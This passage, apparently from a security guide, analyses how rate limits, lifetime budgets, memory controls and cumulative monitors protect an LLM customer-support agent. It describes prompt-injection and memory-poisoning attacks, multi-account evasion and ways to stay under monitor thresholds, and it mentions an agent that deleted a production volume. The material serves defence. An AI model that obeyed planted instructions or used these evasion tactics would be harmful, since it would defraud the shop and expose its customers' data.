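A token cap also has gaps. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounded Autonomy* that running a tool may use no model tokens, so tools need separate limits on the number of calls, their duration and the size of their results. The shop can't assume that its tools have these limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP tools and found that only 17 limited tokens, context growth, repeated calls or cost, and only one of those limited cost.

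### Choosing whom to count

A limit of 20 tickets a day also has to specify who gets the 20:

| Counted by | Attacker it constrains | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Someone who prolongs one ticket | They can open another ticket |
| User account | A customer with one account | They can open more accounts |
| Credential, such as the service account | Everyone who acts through that credential | All customers share one allowance |
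| Content source, such as a document's author | A content contributor | They can use a new name or address |
| Whole organisation | Any number of accounts acting together | One attacker can use up everyone's allowance |

The total that a per-account limit allows grows in direct proportion to the number of accounts. According to the textbook chapter, N senders who each have a bucket of size B and a refill rate of r can together send as much as one sender with a bucket of size NB and a refill rate of Nr.

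*Gone in Six Characters* (2016), a study of shortened web addresses, gives a real example of a rate limit that an attacker could get around by using many accounts. Google's free quota was a million queries a day, so one client would have needed 916 days to try every possible short link to a Google map. The study warned that someone with a few hundred accounts could finish in hours. At that quota, 300 accounts would need about three days, which is longer than the study's estimate but still quick.

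Some attackers use thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for training their own models. The accounts made over 16 million exchanges, about 670 each on average, which might look like ordinary use if each account were viewed alone. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

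Counting requests by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, can be unfair to honest users, though it may seem harder to evade. Snowflake helps people get around internet censorship by connecting them to volunteers' computers. Censors can request these connections repeatedly to find the volunteers and block them. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) explains that honest users often need several tries, may share an address with others, and may reach the system through an intermediary. Snowflake's operators considered limiting requests but decided against it.

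The shop knows its customers, so it could do better by accepting tickets only from people with a paid order and counting tickets by payment card. Each extra identity would then cost the attacker money. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that tying quotas to verified identities improves accountability but takes more administration.

Other attackers have no account to limit. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who controls a tool must wait until a user's request leads the agent to call it. At the shop, honest customers' questions lead to 400 delivery lookups a day. Stricter ticket limits for each customer would hardly reduce that number, so engineers would have to limit what the tool receives and returns.

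### What a patient attacker can take

Suppose the shop keeps its original arrangement, in which the agent can read every customer's record and refund any card, and relies on daily limits. Each customer account may cause the agent to return 500 rows, with one row per customer, and issue five refunds. It may also send 20 tickets. An attacker who uses the full allowance every day gets these results:

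| Attack | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all 200,000 records | 400 days | 40 days |
| Copy the 1,000 most valuable records | 2 days | Less than a day |
| Make one injection succeed within 30 days, at 0.1% per ticket | 45% chance | 99.8% chance |
| Collect $200 refunds for 30 days | $30,000 | $300,000 |

The 400 days is 200,000 divided by 500. A bucket that started full with 500 tokens would shorten it by only one day. The limit gives less protection than this figure suggests, because few thieves need the whole table. If the agent can sort customers by how much they spend, the attacker can ask for the top 500 today and the next 500 tomorrow.

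A limit of 20 tickets a day allows 600 attempts at the injection in 30 days. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. Halving the limit to ten tickets a day would reduce this to 26%, but the attacker could get back to 45% by continuing for another 30 days. The limit does even less against someone with a better attack. At the 2% success rate estimated for a customer who rewords each ticket, the attacker needs 34 attempts for an even chance of success, which takes two days at 20 tickets a day.

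A limit of five $200 refunds a day holds losses to $1,000 a day. Without it, an agent could empty the payments account in 25 minutes, so the limit gives staff far more time to notice. But an attacker could still take $30,000 in 30 days with one account, or all $300,000 with ten. A lifetime budget, which does not renew, would cap the total however long the attacker waited.

A limit for the whole organisation removes most of the advantage of extra accounts. Suppose the agent normally returns 1,000 customer rows a day and the shop caps the total at 1,500. Attackers have 500 rows a day to share, whether they use ten accounts or a hundred, so copying the table takes 400 days again. They could go faster only by using up rows that honest customers need, which staff would soon hear about.

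### When one action is enough

A rate limit does not block the first use of an action it allows. The PocketOS agent deleted the production volume with a single request, so even a limit of one such request a year would not have prevented the deletion.

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) placed instructions in web content such as comments and advertisements, and got agents that operate browsers to turn on a camera, leak files or reload a page endlessly. They recommend limiting how long an agent may work or how many actions it may take, and suggest basing the limit on the user's request. An agent asked to summarise a page, for example, should not need many steps.

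Shapira and colleagues consider rate limits particularly effective against endless reloading. Limits also make sustained abuse harder and unusual behaviour easier to spot. However, they accept that a limit "may not prevent a single high-impact action", and *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. *Mind the Web* still lists rate limiting as relevant to seven of its nine types of attack. That seems too many, because an agent can turn on a camera or leak a file in very few steps.

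An attacker can get many attempts from one action. In the attack Shapira and colleagues describe, someone posts one comment on a popular page and many agents each read it once, so a rate limit on posts or visits would not trigger.

The same could happen at the shop if a supplier sent 300 customers a PDF with hidden instructions and each of them forwarded it. Each account would send only one ticket, well within its limits. If each ticket had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 26% chance of at least one success. Counting by content source would help. For example, the shop could hold a document for inspection once ten customers had forwarded it. However, the agent would already have read the first ten copies, and the supplier could vary the text to make each copy look different.

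### Blocked work and lockouts

Limits strict enough to constrain attackers can also interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested a cap of five consecutive rounds of tool calls on 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted all of them. They then changed the rule to account for how fast the retained text was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, and their full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But they designed the rule using those 60 tasks, so it might do worse on others.

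A spending cap can waste most of the money it allows by stopping a legitimate task shortly before it is finished. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, a cap of $0.10 per task interrupted 9 of 24 legitimate tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of its ten milestones. A schedule that raised the cap to as much as $0.16 as software verified progress interrupted none before completion. They acknowledge that the larger budget may explain the improvement.

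Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off during attacks. When an attacker padded tool results with one very large block of text, their limits cut token use by 77% and lowered the task success rate by only three percentage points. When the attacker inserted unwanted text up to four times per task, the limits cut token use by 23%, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%.

An attacker may want to trigger the limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that padded tool results can use up a session's budget and stop the task, and that without a budget the same attack runs up the bill. The budget therefore limits what the company spends, but the attack can still leave a customer without an answer.

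A limit shared by all customers makes it easier for an attacker to lock others out. If the shop accepted at most 1,500 tickets a day, an attacker with 25 accounts could send 500 of them, and any more from the attacker would shut out honest customers. With 75 accounts, the attacker could fill the whole quota before most customers woke up. A limit for each customer can also cause lockouts if the shop identifies customers by the email address written in the ticket. A stranger could then send 20 tickets using someone else's address and lock that person out for the day.

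The shop can prevent the impersonation by counting only tickets from logged-in customers. It can also reserve one ticket a day for each customer with a recent order, outside the shared quota, and pass excess tickets to staff instead of refusing them. This still takes staff time, but an honest customer with an unusual problem gets an answer.

Any allowance for exceptions needs its own limit, or attackers will use it as a second quota. Chen and colleagues set aside a fixed reserve at the start of each run for continuing interrupted tasks. Retrying, restarting or taking a new identity did not refill it. Under an attack that repeatedly inserted text, agents completed 58% of tasks with the reserve and 21% without it.

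### Setting a limit from normal use

Chen and colleagues derive each budget from how much ordinary tasks use:

budget = (1 + ε) × max(Y, q)

Y is an estimate of the tokens that a demanding but legitimate task needs, q is the most that the first call could use, and ε is a safety margin. They round the result up to a whole number. To find Y, they take a high quantile of use across ordinary tasks, then adjust it according to how well it predicts tasks left out of the calculation. The shop could use a simpler version:

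1. **Choose a harm, a unit and a subject.** To limit refund fraud, for example, count dollars refunded to each customer.
2. **Record normal use for about 90 days.** Leave out known attacks and, as Chen and colleagues do, interrupted tasks, because these don't show how much the complete task would have used.
3. **Find a high quantile.** For a daily limit, the 99.9th percentile is a level that a customer exceeds on only one in 1,000 of the days on which they write.
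4. **Add a margin and test the limit on records from a different period.** This shows how many honest customers it would have affected.
5. **Calculate what an attacker could still get.** Multiply the limit by a plausible number of days and accounts. If the result is unacceptable, reduce the agent's authority, because a lower limit would block more honest customers.
6. **Decide what happens at the limit.** Log cases without enforcing it for the first few weeks, then send them to staff.

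The records used to set a limit should come from the same kind of work the limit will cover. Zhang and colleagues' $0.10 cap was four times the highest cost in one set of ordinary sessions, yet it interrupted more than a third of the longer tasks. Chen and colleagues calculate separate budgets for each model and each area of work.

Suppose the shop follows these steps with a margin of 25% and rounds up. A customer's ticket normally requires that customer's record, and sometimes the record of someone they sent a gift to.

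| What the shop counts for each customer | 99.9th percentile | Limit | One account over 30 days | Ten accounts over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets per day | 4 | 5 | 150 tickets; 14% chance of success at 0.1% each | 1,500 tickets; 78% chance |
| Distinct customers' records per day | 2 | 3 | 90 records | 900 records |
| Refunds per 30 days | $160 | $200 | $200 | $2,000 |

If 900 customers write on a typical day, about one a day will exceed the 99.9th percentile for tickets, and the margin will keep some of these customers under the limit. The limit on records makes the most difference. At three records a day, one account would need 183 years to copy the whole customer table, and ten accounts would need 18 years. Ten accounts could still copy the 900 most valuable records in a month.

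The ticket limit protects the shop much less. When a customer rewords each ticket, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, so the same 150 tickets would give a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

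## Slow attacks spread over weeks or many small steps

The shop's limits renew every day or every 30 days, so an attacker who stays under them can continue for as long as the account stays open. A slow attack spreads its work over time or over many small steps, so that no single step looks alarming. It can take four forms:

- **Rare attempts:** the attacker tries an injection once a week instead of several times a day.
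- **Stored instructions:** text that the agent reads in one session enters its memory and takes effect in a later one.
- **Divided actions:** several mild steps add up to a harmful result.
- **Combined answers:** the attacker works out a protected fact from the answers to permitted questions.

Researchers have studied slow attacks less than quick ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by how long an attack takes to do harm, counting some papers in more than one category. Of the 144 entries, 63 concerned attacks that work immediately and 21 concerned attacks that begin in one session and do harm in another. Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks across sessions, but *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had included memory poisoning in a benchmark two months earlier.

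### One ticket a week

Suppose a customer sends the support agent one reworded injection a week, well under the limit of five tickets a day. If the attempts are independent and each has the 2% success rate estimated for this kind of attacker, the chance that at least one of the 52 tickets sent in a year succeeds is 65%.

The evidence for this form of attack is indirect. Gray Swan's tests measured what 200 attempts can achieve against a model that stays the same. Over a year, however, the shop would probably change its model, and the attacker would have to start learning again.

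A count of flags that never resets works better here than a daily limit. Suppose the shop's software flags half of the customer's injections, and after three flags the shop sends all of that customer's tickets to staff. The attacker gets about six attempts on average, with an 11% chance of success, however far apart the attempts are. If the software also flags one honest ticket in 1,000, a customer who writes 20 honest tickets has about a one-in-a-million chance of collecting three flags. The count should follow the payment card, not the account.

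### Instructions that wait in memory

So far, the support agent has started every ticket with no memory of earlier ones. Suppose the shop adds a memory so that returning customers don't have to repeat themselves. The software saves a summary when a ticket closes, and retrieves the saved entries that seem most relevant when a new ticket opens. An instruction can do harm through this memory only if the software saves it, a later session retrieves it, and the model follows it.

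Chu illustrates the danger with an invented help-desk agent. A customer attaches a PDF receipt to a ticket about a missing refund. The PDF contains an instruction, in tiny text, to remember that the agent should approve a certain user's refunds above $500 without checking them. The agent saves the instruction and replies normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the instruction while handling another ticket and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000.

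Chu says that neither session's log contains evidence of the attack, but that depends on what the logs record. If they included attachments and memory entries, the first log would contain the instruction and the second would show the agent retrieving it. Investigators would still have to connect two routine-looking tickets written six weeks apart.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, from January 2026, measured how well such an attack works on an agent that answers questions about patient records. All the hospital's staff share one memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, tries to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asks about another. These are the attack success rates, as shares of attempts:

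| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine entries | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Only two of the six genuine entries concerned the targeted patient, but they kept the agent from retrieving most of the poisoned entries. The agent retrieved the entries closest in spelling to the question, and the genuine ones usually matched it better. When it retrieved more entries, it picked up the poisoned ones again. Doubling the number of poisoned messages from two to four made little difference.

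The researchers expect the attack to do even worse in a hospital with millions of records. Their experiment is too small to establish this, since it involved one pair of patients and two models that are now old. Some results also seem to come from fewer runs than planned. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attack, so each rate should be a multiple of 2%, but the exact figure behind one of the 6% results is 6.67%.

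They also tried scoring each new entry for trustworthiness before saving it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries and gave each the maximum score, although 54 of them were poisoned.

#### Newer models and fuller memories

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They added hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. In 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system, the agent followed the text in at least one later session. Tuning the text to each system raised the range to 30% to 71%.

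The tuned text often did more harm later than at first. With a memory system called A-MEM, the agent followed it immediately in 19% of runs and in 44% of all later tasks. A security test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the damage.

Yang and colleagues also filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before starting a mixed series of tasks. This weakened the attack on all five systems, in line with the January study, but stopped it completely only on Letta. On the other four, the agent obeyed the attacker's text in 2% to 5% of later tasks, so over a long series the attack still succeeded at least once in 13% to 45% of runs. Without the added conversations, the effect faded over time in every system except Letta, where the agent still obeyed the text in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

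Deleting the original poisoned entry may not remove the poison, because an agent that follows the entry can save a record of its actions that also contains the poison. With A-MEM and the tuned text, 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included at least one of these copies, and 13% contained only copies.

Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted text led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about their users, and that defensive prompts gave inconsistent protection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites results for this type of attack in which one model stored the false memory in 99.8% of tests, and agents took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of the tests in which they retrieved it. These figures don't include how often agents retrieve the memory. If an agent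 retrieved it in one session in ten, a 60% rate would mean the attack succeeded in about 6% of sessions.

The shop can limit the damage by keeping a separate memory for each customer and loading it only for that customer's tickets. A hostile ticket then could not affect other customers, although a supplier's PDF could still plant text in the memory of each customer who forwarded it. The shop should also never let a memory entry authorise anything. In Chu's scenario, a refund service that calculated the maximum from the order records would have ignored the false rule.

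### Harm divided into ordinary steps

Suppose a customer changes their address on Monday, reports a broken kettle on Thursday and receives a replacement. The following week, they ask for a refund on the original order. The agent handles each ticket correctly, but the shop has lost the replacement kettle and the $35 it refunded.

Attackers can split an injection in a similar way. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) explains that blunt commands to ignore all previous instructions no longer work well because they are easy to detect. Its simulated attacker uses a series of tool results to lead the agent gradually from the user's task to a harmful one. Jiang and colleagues tested several kinds of long attack in 644 cases across 28 simulated environments. The agents were highly susceptible, and defences designed for single exchanges did not reliably protect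 them. The malicious skills that Dong and colleagues studied also worked far better as a chain than as a single file.

This evidence comes from laboratories, so it does not show how often criminals split up their attacks. The shop can still prevent the loss on the kettle by requiring that, for each order, refunds plus the value of replacements do not exceed what the customer paid. This rule works even if nobody recognises the three tickets as an attack. However, this kind of rule only works for harms that software can add up, and many harms cannot be measured that way.

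### Secrets pieced together from permitted answers

The support agent's functions return only the current customer's rows, so a customer can't use it to work out other people's data. Suppose the shop adds a reporting agent that gives suppliers totals, such as how much customers in a region spent. To protect individuals, it refuses to answer questions about groups of fewer than 100 customers.

Rules of this kind are old, and so are the attacks on them. In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, considered a database of 12 university employees that answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10 people. Someone wants to know the salary of Dodd, whom they know to be a woman and a professor of computer science. They can't ask about a group of one, so they ask about two larger groups:

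| Question | People in the group | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| **Difference** | **1** | **$15,000** |

The difference of one person confirms that Dodd is the only woman in that position, so her salary is $15,000. The second group is called an individual tracker, because it helps the questioner track down one person.

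A general tracker works for everyone in the database. Let T be a group large enough to ask about, such as all men, and let C be the small protected group. The total for C is:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

The first two totals on the right include each person outside C once and each person in C twice, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. The questioner can find the total for everyone by adding the totals for T and for not T. In the university database, men earn $104,000 in all and women earn $90,000, which makes $194,000. Dodd and the men earn $119,000, while Dodd and the women earn $90,000 because she is already one of the women. Adding these two totals and subtracting $194,000 again gives Dodd's salary of $15,000.

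For a database of n people and a minimum group size of k, a general tracker is any group of between 2k and n − 2k people. At the shop, that is 200 to 199,800 customers, so a general tracker is easy to find. Increasing the minimum would not help much. General trackers become impossible only when the minimum exceeds a quarter of the database, or 50,000 customers, and reports with a minimum that high would be of little use.

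Slowing down the questions would not help much either. A supplier who knows what distinguishes each customer needs four questions to learn the first customer's spending and two for each customer after that. At one question a day, the supplier could learn the spending of about 180 customers in a year. Wang and colleagues tested a similar attack on data agents, and the step-by-step version succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on the four open-source systems.

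An access rule that checks each question separately can't prevent this. *Secure Databases* (1979) criticised the access controls of its day for having no "history of information already given out", and the same criticism applies to the reporting agent.

### Why adding noise is not enough

The reporting agent could add a random error to each answer. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved how large that error has to be to protect privacy in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as a 1 if a customer has ever received a refund and a 0 otherwise. A questioner can choose any group and learn roughly how many of its members have a 1.

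They showed that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an efficient program can reconstruct almost the whole list. The program looks for a list of bits that fits all the blurred answers. A list with many wrong bits gives a noticeably different count for some randomly chosen groups, so enough questions rule it out. For the shop's 200,000 customers, √n is about 447, so, ignoring constant factors, an error of a few dozen customers would not protect the list against someone who could ask unlimited questions.

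The attack requires on the order of n(log n)² questions, which for the shop means tens of millions. Few suppliers could ask that many, so the result matters more as a limit on what noise can achieve than as a practical threat. Dwork and Nissim conclude in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that a database needs less noise if the total number of questions is small compared with its size. That total includes every question, whether they arrive in a day or over ten years.

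### A budget that does not renew

Differential privacy turns this idea into a measurable guarantee. Take two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A method of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every possible set of answers S:

Pr[answer in S | first database] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer in S | second database]

The smaller ε is, the less any answer can reveal about whether that person's record is present. Software can protect a count this way by adding random noise with average size 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the count is off by about ten customers on average, which hardly matters for a group of 5,000 but makes the count for a group of 20 useless.

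Each further answer weakens the guarantee. If every answer has its own independent noise, the probabilities multiply, and so do their limits. After k answers, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). Under this basic composition rule, k answers at ε each use kε of the privacy budget. More refined accounting can make the budget last longer, but every new answer still uses some of it.

Suppose the shop answers at ε = 0.1 and sets a lifetime budget of 1. It can then give ten answers, which together can change the odds that a particular customer is in the data by a factor of at most 2.7. If it instead sets a rate limit of ten answers a day, after 30 days it has given 300 answers, the total ε is 30, and the maximum factor is about ten trillion, so the guarantee is meaningless. A supplier who asked the same question 300 times could average the answers and reduce the typical error from ten customers to less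 than one.

A rate limit, such as a token bucket, therefore only delays the disclosure, while a lifetime budget puts a ceiling on it.

The drawback is that budgets run out for honest users too. *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy Preserving Data Analysis* describes early findings that independent noise allows accurate answers to a moderate number of questions, fewer than the number of people in the database. Even simple questions of some kinds become a problem in large enough numbers. Suppliers must also share one budget for the data, because they can pool their answers. Sharing means that one supplier could use up the whole budget. The shop can avoid this by using the budget for a fixed set of reports that everyone receives. Rereading a report reveals nothing new, but each new edition about the same customers uses more of the budget.

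The support agent can't add noise because it has to return exact records, but it can have a lifetime limit on how many other people's records, such as those of gift recipients, each account can see. The existing daily limit would let ten accounts copy 900 records a month indefinitely. With a lifetime limit of ten records per account, they could copy only 100 in total. A customer who sends gifts to more than ten people would need help from staff.

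### Adding up weak warnings

Budgets work for things that software can count. Hostile text is harder, because detectors usually give each event a suspicion score and raise an alarm only when one score passes a threshold. An attacker can keep every score just below it. A cumulative-sum rule, known as CUSUM, addresses this by adding up the excess:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

Here sₜ is the score of event t, k is a reference level for ordinary events, and g starts at zero. Scores above k increase the sum and scores below k reduce it, but never below zero. Suppose k is 0.43, the alarm is at 0.25, and the threshold for a single event is 0.50:

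| Event | Sum if every score is 0.48 | Sum if every score is 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25, alarm | 0 |

No event passes the single-event threshold, but five events scoring 0.48 together trigger the alarm. Events scoring 0.42 never do, however many there are. Ordinary events can also hide an attack by lowering the sum. If an event scoring 0.30 follows the third event scoring 0.48, the sum falls from 0.15 to 0.02.

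In *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll (2026) tested this rule in June 2026 without setting an alarm level. Corll inserted four mild instructions into records of an agent's work, made harmless insertions for comparison, and measured how much each set raised the sum. The result is reported as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack ranks above a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

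For tasks where the attacker wanted a copy of a code repository, there were only ten trajectories (records of a complete task), four with attacks and six with harmless insertions. The attacks ranked higher in 17 of the 24 possible pairs, an AUC of 0.708. Ranking by the increase in the single highest score gave an AUC of 0.417, so the accumulation seemed to help. But the four attacks came from only three different tasks, and Corll calls the result a demonstration of a mechanism, not a working detector.

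On a broader set of file, download and shopping actions, the AUC fell to 0.167, meaning that harmless insertions usually raised the sum more than attacks did. The underlying detector scored nearly every action at about 0.42, hostile or not. Corll tried values of k from 0.25 to 0.50, and none made the inserted attacks stand out. One low setting appeared to work only because it picked out long tasks. Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a weak signal but cannot create one that is missing from the scores of single events. A different detector might separate these actions better, and adding up its scores could then help.

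### Adding up leaked information

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, June 2026) applies the idea of a running total to leaked secrets. An attacker might extract a password one character at a time, with each reply looking harmless. The paper's monitor compares every reply with the real secret and 16 decoys, estimates how many bits of information the reply reveals, and adds the estimate to the total. It blocks the reply that brings the total to ten bits. Unlike the total in the cumulative-sum rule, this one never falls after a harmless reply, which makes sense because an attacker doesn't forget what they have learned.

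The monitor was tested on 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations, each with four to eight attempts to leak a small part of a credential. It detected the attack in 90% of the conversations, compared with 12% for a classifier that judged each turn separately. The monitor intervened at turn nine on average, by which time the attacker could already have part of the secret.

Chauhan and Revankar call these results preliminary because they wrote the small set of conversations themselves. Most of the attacks the monitor missed came early in the conversation and ended before the total reached the limit. The estimate for one reply also can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so a reply that revealed the whole password at once would stay within the budget and another detector would have to catch it.

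Two gaps would matter more at the shop. The monitor tracks each conversation separately, so an attacker can reset the total by opening another ticket. It also checks the agent's replies but not the arguments of its tool calls, which could carry a secret to an outside service. The shop would have to track the total for each secret across all sessions and check tool calls before running them.

### Keeping records long enough

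An investigator can't connect two sessions if the log of the first was deleted. In Chu's scenario, a shop that deleted its logs after 30 days would still have the fraudulent refund on record but not the PDF that caused it. The log of a document should last at least as long as any memory entry made from it, plus time to investigate. For example, the shop could delete memory entries after 30 days and logs after 90. It should store the logs where the agent can't change them. Keeping everything longer is also risky, because 90 days of tickets is 90,000 messages full of customer data. The shop could keep less detail about routine tickets and store the full text only of documents that led to memory entries.

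Logs also need to record where each piece of text came from. Suppose a supplier's PDF reaches the agent through many customers, and each copy scores 0.48. If the software kept a separate sum for each customer, each sum would reach only 0.05, but a single sum for the supplier would trigger the alarm at the fifth copy. An attacker can change the name on a document, so the software should also group documents by similar wording and by the web addresses they contain.

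An expiry date limits how long a stored instruction can affect the agent. A 30-day limit would have removed the false refund rule in Chu's scenario before the second ticket. This works only if copies keep the date and source of the original. Otherwise, each new summary the agent saved would restart the 30 days. Deleting everything at the same age could also weaken the defence, because genuine entries help crowd out poisoned ones. The shop could delete text from outsiders after 30 days but keep facts from its own order records for longer.

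Credentials should expire for a similar reason. If the shop replaces its payments key every 90 days, a thief who steals the key and waits four months can no longer use it. Replacing the key does not help if the thief can still access the machine and read the new one.

Watching for longer also produces more false alarms. Suppose ordinary tool calls score 0.38 or 0.48 with equal probability. With k at 0.43, the sum would reach 0.25 by chance about once every 30 calls. If the shop carried its sums over from one ticket to the next, its 10,000 calls a day would produce about 330 false alarms. Restarting the sum with each ticket of ten calls would reduce this to about 175, but an attacker could then divide the work between tickets. Carrying the sums over and raising the alarm threshold to 1.0 would leave about 24 false alarms a day, few enough for staff to check, but an attacker could then take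 19 steps at 0.48 without setting off the alarm.

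## Ranking the threats and choosing controls

The shop's lists now contain more threats than its engineers can deal with at once, so they need a way to decide which to tackle first and which controls are worth their cost. They can rate each threat as low, moderate or high, or estimate the yearly loss in dollars.

### Rating threats with attack trees

In MATRA, which Van hamme and colleagues published in May 2026, the analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, rates the business impact of each harm to an asset, and then draws an attack tree for each serious harm. The harm is at the root of the tree, and below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques that could achieve them, and the routes, or vectors, available in this system.

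To steal the shop's customer data, for example, an attacker has to take control of the model's behaviour and also get the data out. The attacker could get it out through an email, a web request or an image link in a reply.

The analyst rates each vector by how well the attacker's skill matches what it requires and how likely it is to succeed against existing controls. A moderate match with no controls gives a high likelihood, and an effective control reduces that to low. The analyst then combines the ratings:

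likelihood of the harm = lowest, over all objectives, of (highest likelihood among that objective's vectors)

The formula takes the highest likelihood among the attack vectors for an objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest vector, and then the lowest likelihood among the objectives, because every objective has to succeed. The risk score is likelihood times impact, with low counted as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, so it runs from 1 to 9.

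Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their scenario, a lone developer who runs a booking platform lets the agent run shell commands, query the live database and answer customers' email.

| Harm | Score at first | Control | Score with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's email makes the agent send out other customers' data | 9 | Sandbox with no network access | 9 |
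| The same | 9 | The sandbox, a list of approved email recipients, and removal of links that carry data | 3 |
| A web page makes the agent run a query that stops the platform | 9 | Limits on query time, query cost and connections | 3 |
| The agent corrupts bookings by mistake | 6 | Read-only database account | 3 |

The sandbox did not lower the score for data theft, because the email tool runs outside it. The developer's messaging app also loads images automatically, so data could leave in an image URL, as in EchoLeak. The sandbox doesn't help with the database harms either, since the agent still needs access to the database.

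These scores are the researchers' judgments, and nobody attacked the agent to check them. A fall from 9 to 3 therefore doesn't mean the risk fell by two-thirds. Three is also the lowest possible score for a high-impact harm, so an adequate control and a perfect one get the same score. The scores also don't account for a control's drawbacks. In the corrupted-bookings example, the developer had asked the agent to cancel unpaid bookings, which it couldn't do with a read-only account. The method is more useful for finding vectors that a proposed control leaves open, as it did with the sandbox.

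### Ranking by expected loss

Expected loss is the chance that something happens in a year multiplied by what it would cost. Suppose the shop makes these estimates for its original arrangement:

| Threat | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass data theft | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Deletion of the database and backups | 2% | $3 million | $60,000 |
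| Refund fraud | 60% | $30,000 | $18,000 |

If the shop counts 2% and 5% as low likelihoods and $30,000 as a low impact, all three threats score 3 in MATRA. Dollar estimates separate them, but the order depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Data theft loses first place if its likelihood is below 3% a year. At 0.5%, a tenth of the original estimate, its expected loss falls to $10,000 and it ranks last.

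The shop expects about 15 hostile documents a year, and the engineers' estimates of the chance that each would succeed range from 0.1% to 13%, so a tenfold error in the risk estimate is quite possible.

The shop can still make some decisions without settling the ranking. A control that prevented nearly all data theft would save almost $100,000 a year on the original estimate and almost $10,000 on the lower one. If it costs $5,000 a year, it is worth buying either way. If it costs $50,000, the decision depends on how likely the theft is, so the engineers have a reason to spend money on testing that estimate.

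Expected loss also doesn't show whether the shop could survive a single incident. If the shop has $1 million in reserve, it can absorb years of refund fraud but not one $3 million deletion, so it might reasonably deal with deletion first even if data theft has the higher expected loss.

### Estimating compromise or assuming it

The 5% figure for data theft includes an estimate of how often attackers can fool the model. The shop could instead assume that an attacker fully directs the model, as *The Stochastic Deputy* does, and ask what damage is still possible.

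Estimating is useful for choosing between models, deciding whether a detector is worth using, and assessing harms that the shop can't prevent by design, such as a misleading reply. It requires repeated testing, and the results can become worthless when a better attacker appears, as happened for several Claude models when Gray Swan improved its attack tool.

It makes sense to assume the agent will be compromised when planning for harms that the shop could not undo or survive. The engineers already did this when they worked out the blast radius and narrowed what one ticket could do. Those limits still hold if attackers improve or the shop changes its model, but they take engineering work and remove some of the agent's useful functions. The assumption also doesn't help rank the remaining threats, because it treats a daily attack and a once-a-century attack as equally certain. Applying it without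 exception would rule out refunds.

The shop can therefore assume compromise when assessing data theft and deletion, and estimate the likelihood of refund fraud. Some systems will be too risky under either approach. David C of the UK's NCSC advises that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

### Removing authority

A model can't misuse a permission it doesn't have, so removing permissions works however the attack is worded. At the shop, this means moving the database owner's password off the machine and replacing general SQL and shell access with a few fixed functions. This makes the agent less flexible, so a customer who can't log in, for example, has to wait for a member of staff.

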